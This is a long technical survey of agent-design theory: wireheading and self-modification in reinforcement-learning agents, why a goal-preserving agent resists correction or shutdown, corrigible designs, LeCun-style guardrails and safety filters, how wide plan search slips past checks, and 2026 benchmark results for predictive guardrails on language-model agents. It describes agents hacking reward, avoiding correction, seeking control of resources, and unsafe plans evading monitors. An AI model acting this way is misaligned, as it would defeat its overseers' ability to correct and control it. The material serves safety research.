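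Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, distinguishes two kinds of agent in the forum post *Stable Pointers to Value II*. A standard reinforcement-learning agent predicts the reward it will receive, and Demski calls its incentive to hack the source of that reward the "easy problem of wireheading". *Observation-utility agents* avoid this problem by evaluating predicted futures with their current utility function. *Embedded Agency* describes a box inside the agent that issues rewards. An agent that tries to get high output from the box will want to hack it. If the agent instead runs each plan's expected outcome through the box before acting, the box gives the plan to hack it a low score.

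The term comes from Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011), which argued that reinforcement learning can only define agents that maximise expected rewards, and that this goal doesn't match human goals. The name is a little misleading because it refers to a utility function that takes the agent's history of interactions as its input, but scoring with the present function is what prevents the hacking.

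That protection fails if the present utility function reads camera images, because it will still give a high score to a plan that fools the camera. Applying the function to the modelled world, as Hibbard proposed, should help. Demski objects that a function learned from labelled examples, such as cases of successful bridge-building, may capture the wrong concept. The concept "situations that people labelled as bridge-building for this system" fits the labels at least as well as real bridge-building does. Extra counterexamples can't separate the two, since nobody can label the same example both ways. Demski suggests asking people to judge made-up cases, including worlds where nobody is labelling anything, but this requires the agent to explain its model in terms people understand.

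An evaluator that refers to people creates what Demski calls the "hard problem of wireheading". Suppose the present utility function scores how well people's preferences are satisfied. *Embedded Agency* considers a drug that makes people care about nothing except taking the drug. The agent could score highly by handing out the drug, without changing its utility function. Demski mentions approval-directed agents as a way around this, which choose each action by how much a person would approve of it instead of planning for high total approval. These agents need a trustworthy model of human judgement, and they may do worse than agents that plan ahead.

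Dewey's own proposal was an agent that learns its utility function. According to *Value learners & wireheading*, such an agent scores every possible future history using the utility functions that would be probable if that history occurred, weighted by their probability. The agent therefore again judges each future by standards that depend on that future, which gives it an incentive to tamper with evidence. Everitt and Hutter found the same incentive in their chess example.

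### Three ways to value a rewrite

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, proved theorems about the distinction between present and future evaluators. At each step, their agent chooses an action and the utility function it will use from the next step on. In a second version of the model, it chooses its next policy directly. Either way, it can make any change to itself at any time. Real agents have fewer options, so a proof that this agent will not modify itself applies to them too.

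They compared three *value functions*, which are ways of computing the expected value of an action at step t:

- **Hedonistic:** E_plan[ Σ_k γ^(k−t) · u_(k+1)(h_k) ]
- **Ignorant:** E_plan[ Σ_k γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k) ]
- **Realistic:** E_real[ Σ_k γ^(k−t) · u_t(h_k) ]

Each sum runs over the present step and all later ones. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later steps. The history h_k contains the actions and observations up to step k, but not the agent's changes to itself. The agent's present utility function is u_t, and u_(k+1) is the one it will have after step k. E_plan is the expectation assuming the agent will stick to the plan it is evaluating, while E_real is the expectation assuming that whichever policy is in force at each step will choose the action.

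Suppose γ is 0.9 and the greenhouse agent gets a utility of 0.5 from its crop on each step it tends the plants, and 0 on each step it doesn't. If it keeps its goal, its total is 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5. If it switches to a trivial utility function that returns 1 whatever happens, its total is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The agent can still tend the plants during the step in which it changes its utility function. After that, every action is equally good under the trivial function, and the example assumes that the agent does nothing.

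| Value function | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Replace |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Keep |

The hedonistic agent scores each later step with the function it will have by then, so it counts the trivial 1s. The ignorant agent scores the future by the crop but assumes that it will go on tending the plants after the change, so it sees no difference between changing its goal and keeping it. If it makes the change, it will get only 0.5. The realistic agent foresees that it will stop tending the plants after the change. If the changed agent has a probability p of tending them anyway, replacing the goal is worth 0.5 + 4.5p by the present function, which is less than 5 unless p is 1.

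Everitt and colleagues proved that all three patterns hold in general. For a hedonistic agent, switching to the utility function that always returns 1 is optimal, because no policy can achieve a total utility above 1/(1 − γ). This remains true even if the agent correctly predicts how the change will affect its later actions. After switching, the agent might try only to survive so that it keeps receiving its new utility, or it might be indifferent to being shut down. An ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it rewrites itself, and might damage its own circuits by accident.

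By the theorem, every policy the realistic agent adopts will still act optimally according to its original utility function. The proof starts with a new policy that would act worse than the old one after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a probability above zero, so adopting that policy would lower the expected value of its present choice. An optimal agent therefore won't adopt it, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

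Everitt and colleagues concluded that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the value function accounts for the consequences of self-modification and evaluates the future using the present utility function. The utility function doesn't have to penalise self-modification, so the agent can still make useful changes, such as switching to a faster program that makes the same choices. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals. According to Everitt and colleagues' account, it will do so only if both conditions hold.

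The three value functions give the same results if the agent cannot change itself. A hedonistic agent would tend the greenhouse exactly as a realistic one does until it found a way to edit its utility function. In the paper's example, a chess agent that maximises reward finds a bug in its text interface and submits a command that permanently sets its utility to 1.

"Harmless" here means harmless as measured by the original utility function, which may itself be a poor proxy. The theorem doesn't rule out the chess agent hacking the chess program to report wins that never happened. It also assumes that the observations the agent expects don't depend on its changes to itself. If a neighbour would donate crops worth 7 to any greenhouse agent whose code showed a cooperative goal, a realistic agent that could otherwise expect 5 would have a good reason to rewrite its goal.

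An agent with a learned world model may not know what each rewrite of itself will do. If it compares many rewrites using imperfect forecasts, it will tend to choose one whose forecast is too high, as it does with any other plan. A bad rewrite can be harder to undo than a bad plan, because the new program may have no reason to undo it. *On The Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (2025) similarly argues that when a learning system chooses changes to itself by how much they raise its utility on limited evidence, this extra layer of selection can overfit that evidence.

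### Hibbard's earlier result

Hibbard had already proved a similar result in 2012. He wanted to know whether an agent whose utility function gave it no reason to delude itself might replace that function with one that did. In his model, a policy π takes a history h and returns both an action a′ and the policy π′ to use next. The value of a policy is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ · v(π′, ha′)

where v(π′, ha′) is averaged over the observations that might follow. The agent chooses the action and next policy with the highest value. Since u is its present utility function and π′ is the policy that will really be in force, this is a realistic value function.

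Hibbard showed that this agent always keeps its policy. If switching policies after some history had a strictly higher value than keeping the current one, the new policy would have to do better after at least one possible next observation. This is impossible, because the current policy already picks the best available combination of action and next policy after every observation.

The proposition assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can't read or write the agent's program, and that the agent changes its policy only for a strict improvement. Hibbard thought the last assumption was reasonable because self-modification takes effort, but the result depends heavily on it. In the greenhouse example, even the ignorant agent would keep its goal under this rule, because keeping it and changing it both have a value of 5.

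Everitt and colleagues made the same criticism in general terms. Hibbard's result shows only that some optimal policy leaves the agent unchanged, which is also true of ignorant agents. Their own theorem covers every optimal policy, however it breaks ties. The difference could matter for an agent with an imperfect world model. A forecast error of 0.01 in favour of the rewrite would make the ignorant agent change its goal, whereas the realistic agent would keep its goal for any error below 4.5.

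Hibbard's proposition also seems to imply that the agent will never improve its world model. He replied that an agent can't use its current model's predictions to judge whether another model is better. It has to compare models against its past observations, which it already does as part of ordinary learning.

### Why a loyal agent may resist correction

An agent that judges the future by its present utility function will protect that function even if the function is wrong. Suppose the greenhouse owner wants basil, but the agent's utility function rewards tomatoes. The agent expects a utility of 5 if nobody corrects it. After a correction it would neglect the tomatoes, which would give a utility of 1 by its present function. A realistic agent would therefore give up any amount of utility below 4 to avoid the correction.

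Everitt and colleagues acknowledged this cost and described two others. A realistic agent that learns its values by changing its utility function in response to evidence has an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also remove its tendency to explore, because exploring usually lowers expected utility in the short run. An agent that stops exploring can get stuck with a wrong world model, so protecting the utility function can make prediction errors last longer.

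*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) used causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects, to explain where the resistance comes from. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to the reward it is trying to maximise. Such a path shows only that the agent might have a reason.

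An ordinary reinforcement-learning agent's actions can affect its future reward function and, through it, its future reward, so the agent may have an incentive to change the function. Scoring the future with the present reward function removes this incentive. If the agent also predicts its own later behaviour, however, its future reward function still matters, because it affects the agent's later actions and therefore the states that the present function scores. The agent can then act to make sure that its later actions serve its present goal, and the simplest way to do that is to keep its reward function unchanged.

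They illustrated this with a small grid where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent steps on the user's square, the user corrects both values. The agent can also flip the values itself by stepping on other squares. An optimal agent that maximises the reward it receives sets both values to +1 and collects everything. An optimal agent that predicts its own later choices and scores the future with its current reward function avoids the user and collects rocks.

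The same reasoning applies to changes in the world model. Suppose a reward function reads the agent's beliefs directly, and one model encodes 90 per cent confidence in a ripe crop as (0.9, 0.1). If a new model encodes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), the unchanged reward function will encourage the opposite behaviour. An agent that foresees this may try to keep its old model, or adjust its reward function whenever the model changes. This complicates Hibbard's claim that better models come with ordinary learning, because the agent may have a reason to prevent that learning.

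Valuing approval does not make an agent open to correction. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* points out that an agent which plans for the highest total approval will avoid being shut down, since it can't receive approval afterwards. An agent may also accept feedback but no longer be able to learn from it. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that an agent which keeps expanding its own range of hypotheses can reach a point where a limited amount of correction no longer generalises to new cases.

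### Designs that accept correction

In one design from the reward-tampering paper, the agent scores the future with its present reward function and plans as if that function will determine all its later actions. In the basil example, it predicts a score of 5 with or without the correction, so it won't give up anything to avoid it. In the grid, the user's square lies on the agent's direct route, so the agent passes through it, has its reward function corrected and collects diamonds.

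This is essentially the ignorant value function, which was dangerous because the agent didn't care whether it damaged itself. The same indifference makes the agent open to correction. Everitt and colleagues accepted this trade-off and wrote that the choice depends on whether it matters more that the agent protects its reward function from accidents or that it lets the user change it. An indifferent agent also has no reason to seek correction, so if the user's square were in a distant corner of the grid, the agent would go on collecting rocks.

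Q-learning may naturally ignore later changes because it estimates an action's value by assuming that the best-looking actions will follow. Some versions of SARSA, another common algorithm, may naturally take these changes into account because SARSA learns from the actions the agent actually takes next.

A second design gives the agent a reason to seek correction. The agent tries to maximise the reward function that the user intends, and it treats the user's actions as evidence about that function. In the grid, if it trusts the user's information, it goes straight to the user and then collects diamonds. While it is uncertain, it can also plan for several possible goals, which may make it more careful about side effects. However, nothing in the design limits its incentive to gather evidence, and Everitt and colleagues noted that it might forcefully interrogate the user.

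The designers of such an agent have to specify in advance how the user's behaviour depends on the intended goal. The agent can't learn this relationship from data, because it never observes the intended reward. If the specification is wrong, the agent may ignore a valid correction. For example, if it believes the owner is equally likely to type "grow basil" whichever crop they want, the message gives it no evidence about the goal, and it will go on growing tomatoes.

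A third design avoids this by having the agent predict the reward function that the user would have given it if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and then maximise that function. If the safe policy in the grid is to go to the user and stay there, the agent predicts that it would have ended up with a reward for diamonds. It gains nothing from manipulating the user, because its real actions can't change the hypothetical outcome. But it needs a causal model of how the user makes corrections, and it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. For example, if the owner asks for basil only after seeing a glut of tomatoes, and the safe policy would have produced no glut, the agent would ignore the request.

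These guarantees rest on three assumptions. The reward function must affect the world only through the agent's actions, it must score states of the world rather than later versions of itself, and, for most of the designs, the user's changes to it must reveal nothing else about what will happen. A greenhouse owner who corrects the agent because a frost is coming breaks the last assumption, since the correction is also evidence of the frost. An agent that predicts its own later choices might then provoke or prevent corrections because of that information.

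Everitt and colleagues suggested combining the designs. The agent would learn from the user's input but ignore the effects of later changes to its learning process. If the learning went wrong, the user could switch off the learning and leave the agent with a fixed reward function, which the agent would let the user edit. They left it to later work to turn these principles into practical algorithms and test them in settings where agents can tamper with their rewards.

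## The view that constraints on predicted states can keep a planner safe

An agent that accepts correction still follows a flawed utility function until someone corrects it. Some researchers would limit the harm by ruling out plans that lead to unacceptable states, however highly they score. Designers then have to describe what the agent must avoid, which may be easier than describing everything people want. A greenhouse owner who can't define a good crop can still specify that the temperature must stay below 40 degrees.

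### LeCun's architecture

The best-known proposal of this kind is in computer scientist Yann LeCun's paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), which outlines an agent with separate modules. A perception module estimates the state of the world, an actor proposes sequences of actions, and a world model predicts the states that would follow. A cost module then gives each state a single number for the agent's "discomfort". The agent looks for the plan with the lowest total cost, which is equivalent to looking for the plan with the highest utility.

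The cost module contains an *intrinsic cost*, a hard-wired measure of immediate discomfort. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints as examples. It also contains a *critic*, a trainable network that predicts future values of the intrinsic cost, so the agent can account for consequences beyond the steps it simulates. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023) likens the whole cycle to model-predictive control, a standard engineering method in which a controller simulates several steps ahead, carries out the start of the best plan and plans again.

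LeCun wanted the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that neither learning nor outside interference could make the agent drift towards bad behaviour. This would also stop the agent from rewriting its own scoring function, though a robot that can open its own casing might still be able to change it.

LeCun's lecture slides *Objective-Driven AI* (2024) added an explicit safety component. A *task objective* measures how far the predicted outcome is from the goal, while *guardrail objectives* are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety". The guardrails apply to every state along the predicted trajectory, so a plan can't pass through a dangerous state on its way to a harmless one. They also apply at every level of planning. In LeCun's example of travelling from New York to Paris, a high-level plan includes getting to the airport, and a lower-level plan covers finding a taxi. When the result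 of a plan differs from the prediction, the agent can use the discrepancy to adjust its world model or critic.

LeCun contrasts this design with language models. In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that are safe by design instead of by fine-tuning. He still held a similar view in April 2026, when he told an audience at Brown that almost none of today's AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, which "might be dangerous" (Brown University, *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI*, 2026). His new company, AMI Labs, says world models will let agents plan "subject to safety guardrails". Neither the lecture report nor the company's statement explains what a guardrail would contain or how anyone would test it.

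### Penalties and constraint sets

LeCun's slides describe guardrails as costs that the planner minimises together with the task cost. The company's phrase "subject to" suggests conditions that every plan must satisfy. The planner may choose a different plan depending on which design is used.

Suppose a delivery robot has to stay at least 1 m away from people. A plan a leads to the predicted states ŝ₁, …, ŝ_H. If the guardrail is a cost, the planner minimises

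T(ŝ_H) + λ · Σ_k G(ŝ_k)

where T is the task cost of the final state, G(ŝ_k) is the number of metres by which state k breaches the limit, and λ sets the weight of the guardrail. A route through a crowd takes 10 minutes and breaches the limit by 0.5 m at one step. A detour takes 16 minutes and breaches nothing. If the task cost is the time in minutes and λ is 10, the crowded route costs 10 + 5 = 15, so the robot takes it. The robot chooses the detour if λ is above 12, but whatever the weight, a large enough saving of time can outweigh a breach.

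With a constraint set, the planner minimises T only over the plans in

A_safe = { a : G(ŝ_k) = 0 for every k }

The planner can't choose the crowded route, however much time it would save, because the constraint removes that route from its options. The constraint may rule out every option, though, so designers have to provide a fallback such as stopping.

The definition applies the limit to the predicted states ŝ, so it excludes every plan that the world model predicts will breach the limit, but a plan that will really breach it stays in the set if the model fails to predict the breach. The function G can also be a poor measure of what the designers intended. For example, if G measures the distance to people the robot has recognised, the constraint does not protect someone the robot fails to recognise under a blanket.

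### Safe sets and safety filters

A robot can be within every limit and still be unable to avoid breaching one. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 m from people and is moving at 2 m/s towards someone 2.5 m away. If it can't steer around them and can slow down by at most 1 m/s every second, it needs 2 m to stop, so it will end up 0.5 m from the person even if it brakes as hard as it can straight away.

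Control engineers therefore work with a *safe set*, which contains the states from which some sequence of actions avoids failure indefinitely. One way to compute it uses the recursion

V(s) = min{ ℓ(s), max_a V(f(s, a)) }

where ℓ(s) is the margin by which state s satisfies the limit, negative if it breaches it, and f(s, a) is the next state according to the world model. V(s) is the smallest margin the agent will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on, and the safe set contains every state where V(s) is at least 0. The robot in the example has a current margin of 1.5 m, but V(s) is −0.5 m.

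A *safety filter* uses this set to check another planner's actions. It allows a proposed action if the predicted next state is in the safe set, and otherwise substitutes a safer action, such as the one with the highest V. The planner can pursue any goal by any method, and the filter intervenes only near the edge of the set.

Some failures, such as spilling the contents of a bag, are hard to define with a formula. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used a classifier instead. They trained a world model on camera images, trained the classifier to recognise failures from the model's internal (latent) state, and computed the safe set in that latent space. In their experiments, the resulting safety filter kept a robot arm from spilling a bag's contents or toppling cluttered objects, even when a person was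 steering the arm.

Such a filter relies on both a learned model and a learned definition of failure. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, warned that the filter may confidently classify a risky situation as safe if the training data contained nothing similar. Their version also steers the robot away from states where the model's predictions are very uncertain, an approach similar to the uncertainty penalties pessimistic planners use.

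### How search gets past a check

A check that works well on one plan at a time can fail when a planner searches many plans. Suppose the delivery robot's planner considers 1,000 routes through a crowd, each of which would breach the clearance limit by 0.5 m. The world model's errors in predicting clearance are independent across routes and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.2 m. A route passes the check if the model overestimates its clearance by at least 0.5 m, or 2.5 standard deviations. Each route has about a 0.6 per cent chance of passing.

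The check therefore stops 99.4 per cent of these plans, but on average about six of the 1,000 pass. There is a 99.8 per cent chance that at least one passes. If the routes through the crowd are shorter than every safe route, the planner chooses one that passed.

The search selects for short routes, not for errors about clearance, but these errors let some unsafe short routes pass. If 1,000 safe routes were just as short and all of them passed, the search would pick an unsafe route only about 6 times in 1,006. The danger arises when breaking the rule would help with the task, which is also when the rule is most needed.

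The designers could require an extra margin of 0.2 m. A route that would actually breach the limit by 0.5 m then needs a prediction error of 0.7 m, or 3.5 standard deviations, to pass. The expected number that pass drops to about 0.2 among 1,000 plans, but is still about 23 among 100,000. A margin that is large enough for a planner may therefore be too small when the same planner runs on a faster computer and compares more plans.

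If the errors are normally distributed, the margin only needs to grow from 0.2 m to about 0.42 m to bring the expected number among 100,000 plans back to 0.2. Heavy-tailed errors require a much larger margin. If the chance of an error larger than x falls as x to the power −3, and errors above 0.7 m are as common as before, the hundredfold increase in plans would require a margin of about 2.7 m, which would keep the robot out of most corridors.

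Extra margins also exclude safe plans. A route that really satisfies the limit with 0.1 m to spare passes the original check 69 per cent of the time, but only 31 per cent of the time when the 0.2 m margin is added.

The example is pessimistic in assuming that errors are independent. If the model misjudges one person's position by the same amount in every plan, all 1,000 routes pass together or none do, and a breach gets through only 0.6 per cent of the time. But a planner that uses gradients to adjust each plan can move directly towards a region where the model overestimates the clearance, instead of finding one by chance.

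### Proofs about a world model

If a proof covers every plan, a larger search can't find an exception. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) describes a family of research programmes that aim for this assurance. Each combines a world model, which is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, with a *safety specification*, which states what effects are acceptable. A *verifier* then produces a checkable proof that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model.

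In the robot example, a proof of safety would require the world model to bound the error in its predicted clearance, for example by guaranteeing that the prediction is never more than 0.6 m too high. If the bound holds, a route with a predicted clearance of at least 1.6 m is safe, however many routes the planner considered. Normally distributed errors have no such bound, so a verifier could at most limit the probability of a breach, and that limit would have to account for the size of the search.

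The guarantee also depends on the accuracy of the world model. A proof that the robot keeps its distance from everyone in the model doesn't protect a child whom the model leaves out. The programme therefore moves the difficulty from the planner to the people who must establish that the model's bounds hold and that the specification covers the harms that matter. This seems much more feasible for a lift or a chemical plant than for an agent that acts throughout society.

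### Byrnes's criticisms

The main published criticism of LeCun's proposal concerns the intrinsic cost module. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, accepted that the architecture might lead to controllable AI but argued that nobody knows what code to put in that module. LeCun briefly suggests contents such as hunger, pain and curiosity, as well as social drives such as enjoying people's company and praise.

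Byrnes argued that hunger, pain and curiosity all reward an agent for gaining control. If an agent's hunger is triggered by a low battery and it predicts that people might refuse to recharge it, it can lower its expected cost by persuading them or by securing its own power supply. It has a similar reason to take control if people might cause it pain or fail to give it anything new to explore. This is an example of *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of very different goals to share useful intermediate steps, such as staying alive and acquiring resources.

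Byrnes argued that leaving these drives out may not solve the problem. Curiosity may be necessary for the agent to learn at all, and a useful goal such as designing a better solar cell creates similar incentives. People also feel hunger and pain, yet they make good colleagues if others treat them well. Byrnes attributed this to motives such as kindness and respect for norms, which an AI would not have unless somebody built them in.

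Guardrails could forbid particular ways of taking control, but drives like these would make the forbidden plans attractive. The planner would then be like the delivery robot whose shortest routes all go through the crowd, and even a rare error in the check would be enough to let a forbidden plan through.

Byrnes also objects that both parts of the cost module have to withstand the agent's own search. LeCun's paper doesn't explain how to measure a social drive, so Byrnes guessed at a method. People would rate video frames on, for example, whether anyone nearby is joyful or in pain. A neural network would learn to predict the ratings, and the designers would then freeze it inside the intrinsic cost. An AI could earn excellent ratings by strapping people to beds and drugging them until they praised it constantly. It might also make films of happy people and discover odd textures that push the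 network's ratings far higher than any real event could. Because the network is frozen, it can't learn from this mistake.

The same optimisation pressure applies to the critic. An AI that can invent new technology will consider plans unlike anything in the critic's training data. If the critic greatly underestimates the cost of one such plan, a wide search is likely to find that plan. The critic's errors are prediction errors, unlike those of the frozen network, which are proxy errors.

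*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) contains a small-scale example of a misleading cost function. Its planner adjusts actions by gradient descent to bring the predicted final state close to a goal in the model's latent space. In Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into position, the cost was low in a region that did not correspond to the right final position. A second cost term, with a weight of 10, was added to decode the predicted final state and compare it with the desired one. This raised the cost of the misleading region, so the planner moved towards plans that scored well on both terms. However, the decoder also works from the model's predictions, so an error in them can distort both terms at once.

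### Replies to Byrnes

A commenter objected that Byrnes had misread the architecture, because the intrinsic cost takes the world model's latent state as its input, not raw video. This could make the frozen network harder to fool with strange textures. Byrnes agreed that it might help but thought both problems would remain. People would also find latent states harder to label, because they include how the AI represents a situation. If someone feels physically well but is distressed, the right label may depend on which of the two the AI is representing. The latent variables also change as the world model learns, while the cost that takes them as input is supposed to stay fixed.

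The same difficulty arose for de Blanc's agent, whose utility function lost its meaning when the agent replaced its model. Another commenter suggested slowing the world model's learning so that people and the other modules could keep up, and training separate networks to translate latent states into readable text. The commenter thought the upper levels of the model might have to stay unchanged for about five years at a time.

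The same person expanded these replies into a longer defence, arguing that conflict between social and selfish drives might be useful, since people live with it too and a completely obedient robot could be dangerous in the wrong hands. They suggested that a separate module could track how much each kind of drive contributes to the agent's plans. Saving power might be expected to dominate when a robot plans an arm movement, and other people's wellbeing when it plans its day. An unusual balance would trigger new planning. They conceded that this monitor could fail and that a robot able to tamper with itself could also tamper with the monitor. They also proposed training parts of the critic to judge plans by the standards of fields such as ethics and science. One response was that nobody could say what code would do this.

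Byrnes himself thought the architecture makes the problem easier in one way, because the world model and the critic are separate data structures. Researchers therefore know where to find each one and what it does, even if its contents are hard to interpret. He also saw promise in penalising plans that differ too much from past experience, which is related to limiting actions to the range seen in training. But the obvious versions would stop an AI from learning new things or doing original research.

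### The nearest plan that isn't blocked

A constraint removes some plans but doesn't change how the rest are scored. Suppose the greenhouse agent has learned to hang a photograph in front of its camera, and its designers forbid it from covering the lens. The table lists the agent's options.

| Plan | Predicted score | Value to the owner |
|---|---|---|
| Hang a photograph over the lens | 100 | 0 |
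| Fill the greenhouse with plastic plants | 97 | 0 |
| Paint dead leaves green | 95 | 0 |
| Grow a healthy crop | 80 | 80 |

After the ban, the agent buys plastic plants. If the designers forbid those too, it paints dead leaves. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, called this the problem of the *nearest unblocked strategy*, because the agent moves to a plan as similar to the forbidden one as the ban allows. Each ban lowers the agent's score slightly, but the owner doesn't benefit until the designers have banned every bad plan that scores higher than a healthy crop. A large space of plans could contain thousands of such bad plans, most of which the designers have never thought of.

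LeCun's guardrails partly answer this objection because they constrain predicted states instead of particular methods. A rule that every visible leaf must belong to a living plant would exclude all three tricks. But to apply the rule, the agent needs a variable in its world model that represents living plants and not things that look like them, so the rule is subject to the pointers problem.

The objection is strongest when a constraint has to compensate for a bad objective. It is weaker against a limit on speed or distance, which instead prevents a harm that the designers can name and measure. An agent that stays just inside such a limit has done what they asked.

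### Guardrails for language-model agents

In 2026, several research groups tested predictive guardrails on agents that use a language model to operate computers and other tools. These guardrails predict the consequences of a proposed action and intervene if they look dangerous. These agents don't search through thousands of plans, so the tests mainly measure how accurately the guardrails judge the actions an agent happens to propose.

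Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, used a language model as the world model. It receives the current screen, the proposed action, the task and a list of safety policies. It describes the likely next screen and the longer-term effects in words, then names any policies the action would violate. A fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score r(a), and the allowed actions are

A_safe = { a ∈ A : r(a) ≤ τ }

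where A contains the agent's proposals and τ is a threshold. If this set is empty, the agent receives an explanation of the risk, revises its plan and tries again, up to a maximum number of attempts.

Chen and colleagues tested the system with a GPT-4o agent that submitted one action at a time. A language model judged whether the agent had complied with the policies. OS-Harm covers harmful behaviour in desktop applications, and WASP covers instructions that attackers hide in web pages. HarmonyGuard is an earlier guardrail that judges actions without predicting their consequences.

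| Guardrail | Compliance, OS-Harm | Success, OS-Harm | Compliance, WASP | Success, WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These are good results, especially because the agent both completed more tasks and broke fewer rules. The evidence that predicting long-term consequences helps is weaker. The published percentages imply that OS-Harm contained 44 tasks with long-term risks. The unguarded agent complied with the policies on 41 of them, and the agent with SafePred complied on all 44. A general safety prompt also led to full compliance, but the agent then completed only one of the 44 tasks.

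The success rate on these tasks also appears to be wrong. The study gives it as 35.0 per cent, the same as the rate for all OS-Harm tasks, but the total and the rate for short-term risks together imply 11 successes out of 44, or 25.0 per cent. When Chen and colleagues removed the long-term predictions, the success rate was 22.7 per cent, or 10 successes, only one fewer than the corrected figure.

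*DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller world model that doesn't generate text. The model keeps a compact running summary of what the agent has done and predicts how the proposed action would change that summary. It then uses the prediction to estimate both the immediate danger and the danger that has built up over several steps. In a comparison of the two systems, a check took about 25 milliseconds with DreamGuard and more than 7 seconds with SafePred.

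Lin and colleagues set the alarm threshold using runs they knew to be safe. They recorded the highest risk score in each run and chose a threshold that only a small share of these scores exceeded. With 99 safe runs and a target of 5 per cent false alarms, for example, the threshold is the 95th-lowest of the 99 scores. If new safe runs resemble the old ones, at most about 5 per cent of them will trigger an alarm.

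They trained and calibrated the system on a benchmark called SafetyDrift, where risk accumulates over several steps, and applied it unchanged to three others.

| Benchmark | Unsafe runs flagged | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift (held-out runs) | 96.3% | 3.7% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% |
| Agent Security Bench | 74.2% | 13.6% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% |

The system still caught about three quarters of the unsafe runs on unfamiliar benchmarks, but its false-alarm rate varied widely because the new safe runs did not resemble the ones used for calibration. Even the SafetyDrift figures are uncertain, since they could have come from a test on as few as 27 unsafe and 27 safe runs. In a live test with an agent based on GPT-5.1, the guardrail reached a safety rate of 72.9 per cent and preserved 90.4 per cent of the agent's usefulness on harmless tasks.

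Prediction contributed to these results. On ASSE-Security, the full system raised false alarms on 9.8 per cent of safe runs. A version that scored the current state instead of the predicted next state raised false alarms on 25.4 per cent and caught slightly fewer unsafe runs.

Lin and colleagues also retested SafePred, which flagged only 14.7 to 37.5 per cent of unsafe runs, depending on the benchmark. This result doesn't directly contradict the high compliance rates in the original study, because compliance includes every task on which the agent would have behaved well without a guardrail, whereas the retest counted only unsafe runs. But it does suggest that a compliance rate of 99 per cent is a poor measure of how many dangerous actions a guardrail would catch.

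The two systems also respond differently to a dangerous action. DreamGuard stops the run, while SafePred asks the agent for another proposal, which gives an unsafe plan more chances to pass the check. If a check misses 20 per cent of unsafe actions and an agent keeps proposing new variants of one, a variant will pass within three attempts about half the time. An agent that understands the explanation may propose something safer instead.

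*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the least favourable results. The study compared agents without predictions, agents that could choose to consult a prediction, and agents with a guardrail that blocked actions when it predicted a violation. The world model was usually the agent's own language model. The table compares the unguarded agents with those whose actions the guardrail could block, on digital office work and simulated household tasks.

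| Agent's language model | Safety score, digital | Task completion, digital | Confirmed safe success, household |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

Blocking improved the safety score of all four agents on digital work, though two of them completed noticeably fewer tasks. On household tasks, the share of runs that were both successful and confirmed safe rose for Gemini and fell for the other three, though only slightly for Qwen and GPT. With the guardrail, the agents used 6.31 times as many tokens on digital work and 3.15 times as many on household tasks. Optional predictions were less useful and lowered the safety score of two agents on digital work.

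Zhao and colleagues then gave the Qwen agent irrelevant text in place of the guardrail's predictions. The safety score rose by a further 3.5 points, but task completion fell by 10.5. When they inverted the predictions instead, the safety score reached 90.1 and task completion fell to 13.7. Much of the apparent benefit can therefore come from interrupting the agent, because it breaks fewer rules when it gets less done.

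They also let the guardrail run each action in a copy of the environment to observe the immediate result instead of predicting it. The safety score was 84.7, almost the same as with ordinary predictions, and violations still occurred later in the task. Better prediction of the next step alone would probably not have helped this agent much. In separate tests on recorded runs, several world models were much worse at recognising risks beyond the next action, even when their overall accuracy stayed fairly high. Most steps in these runs were safe, so a model could miss many of the dangerous ones and still be right most of the time.

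## The view that the agent should plan for the worst its models allow

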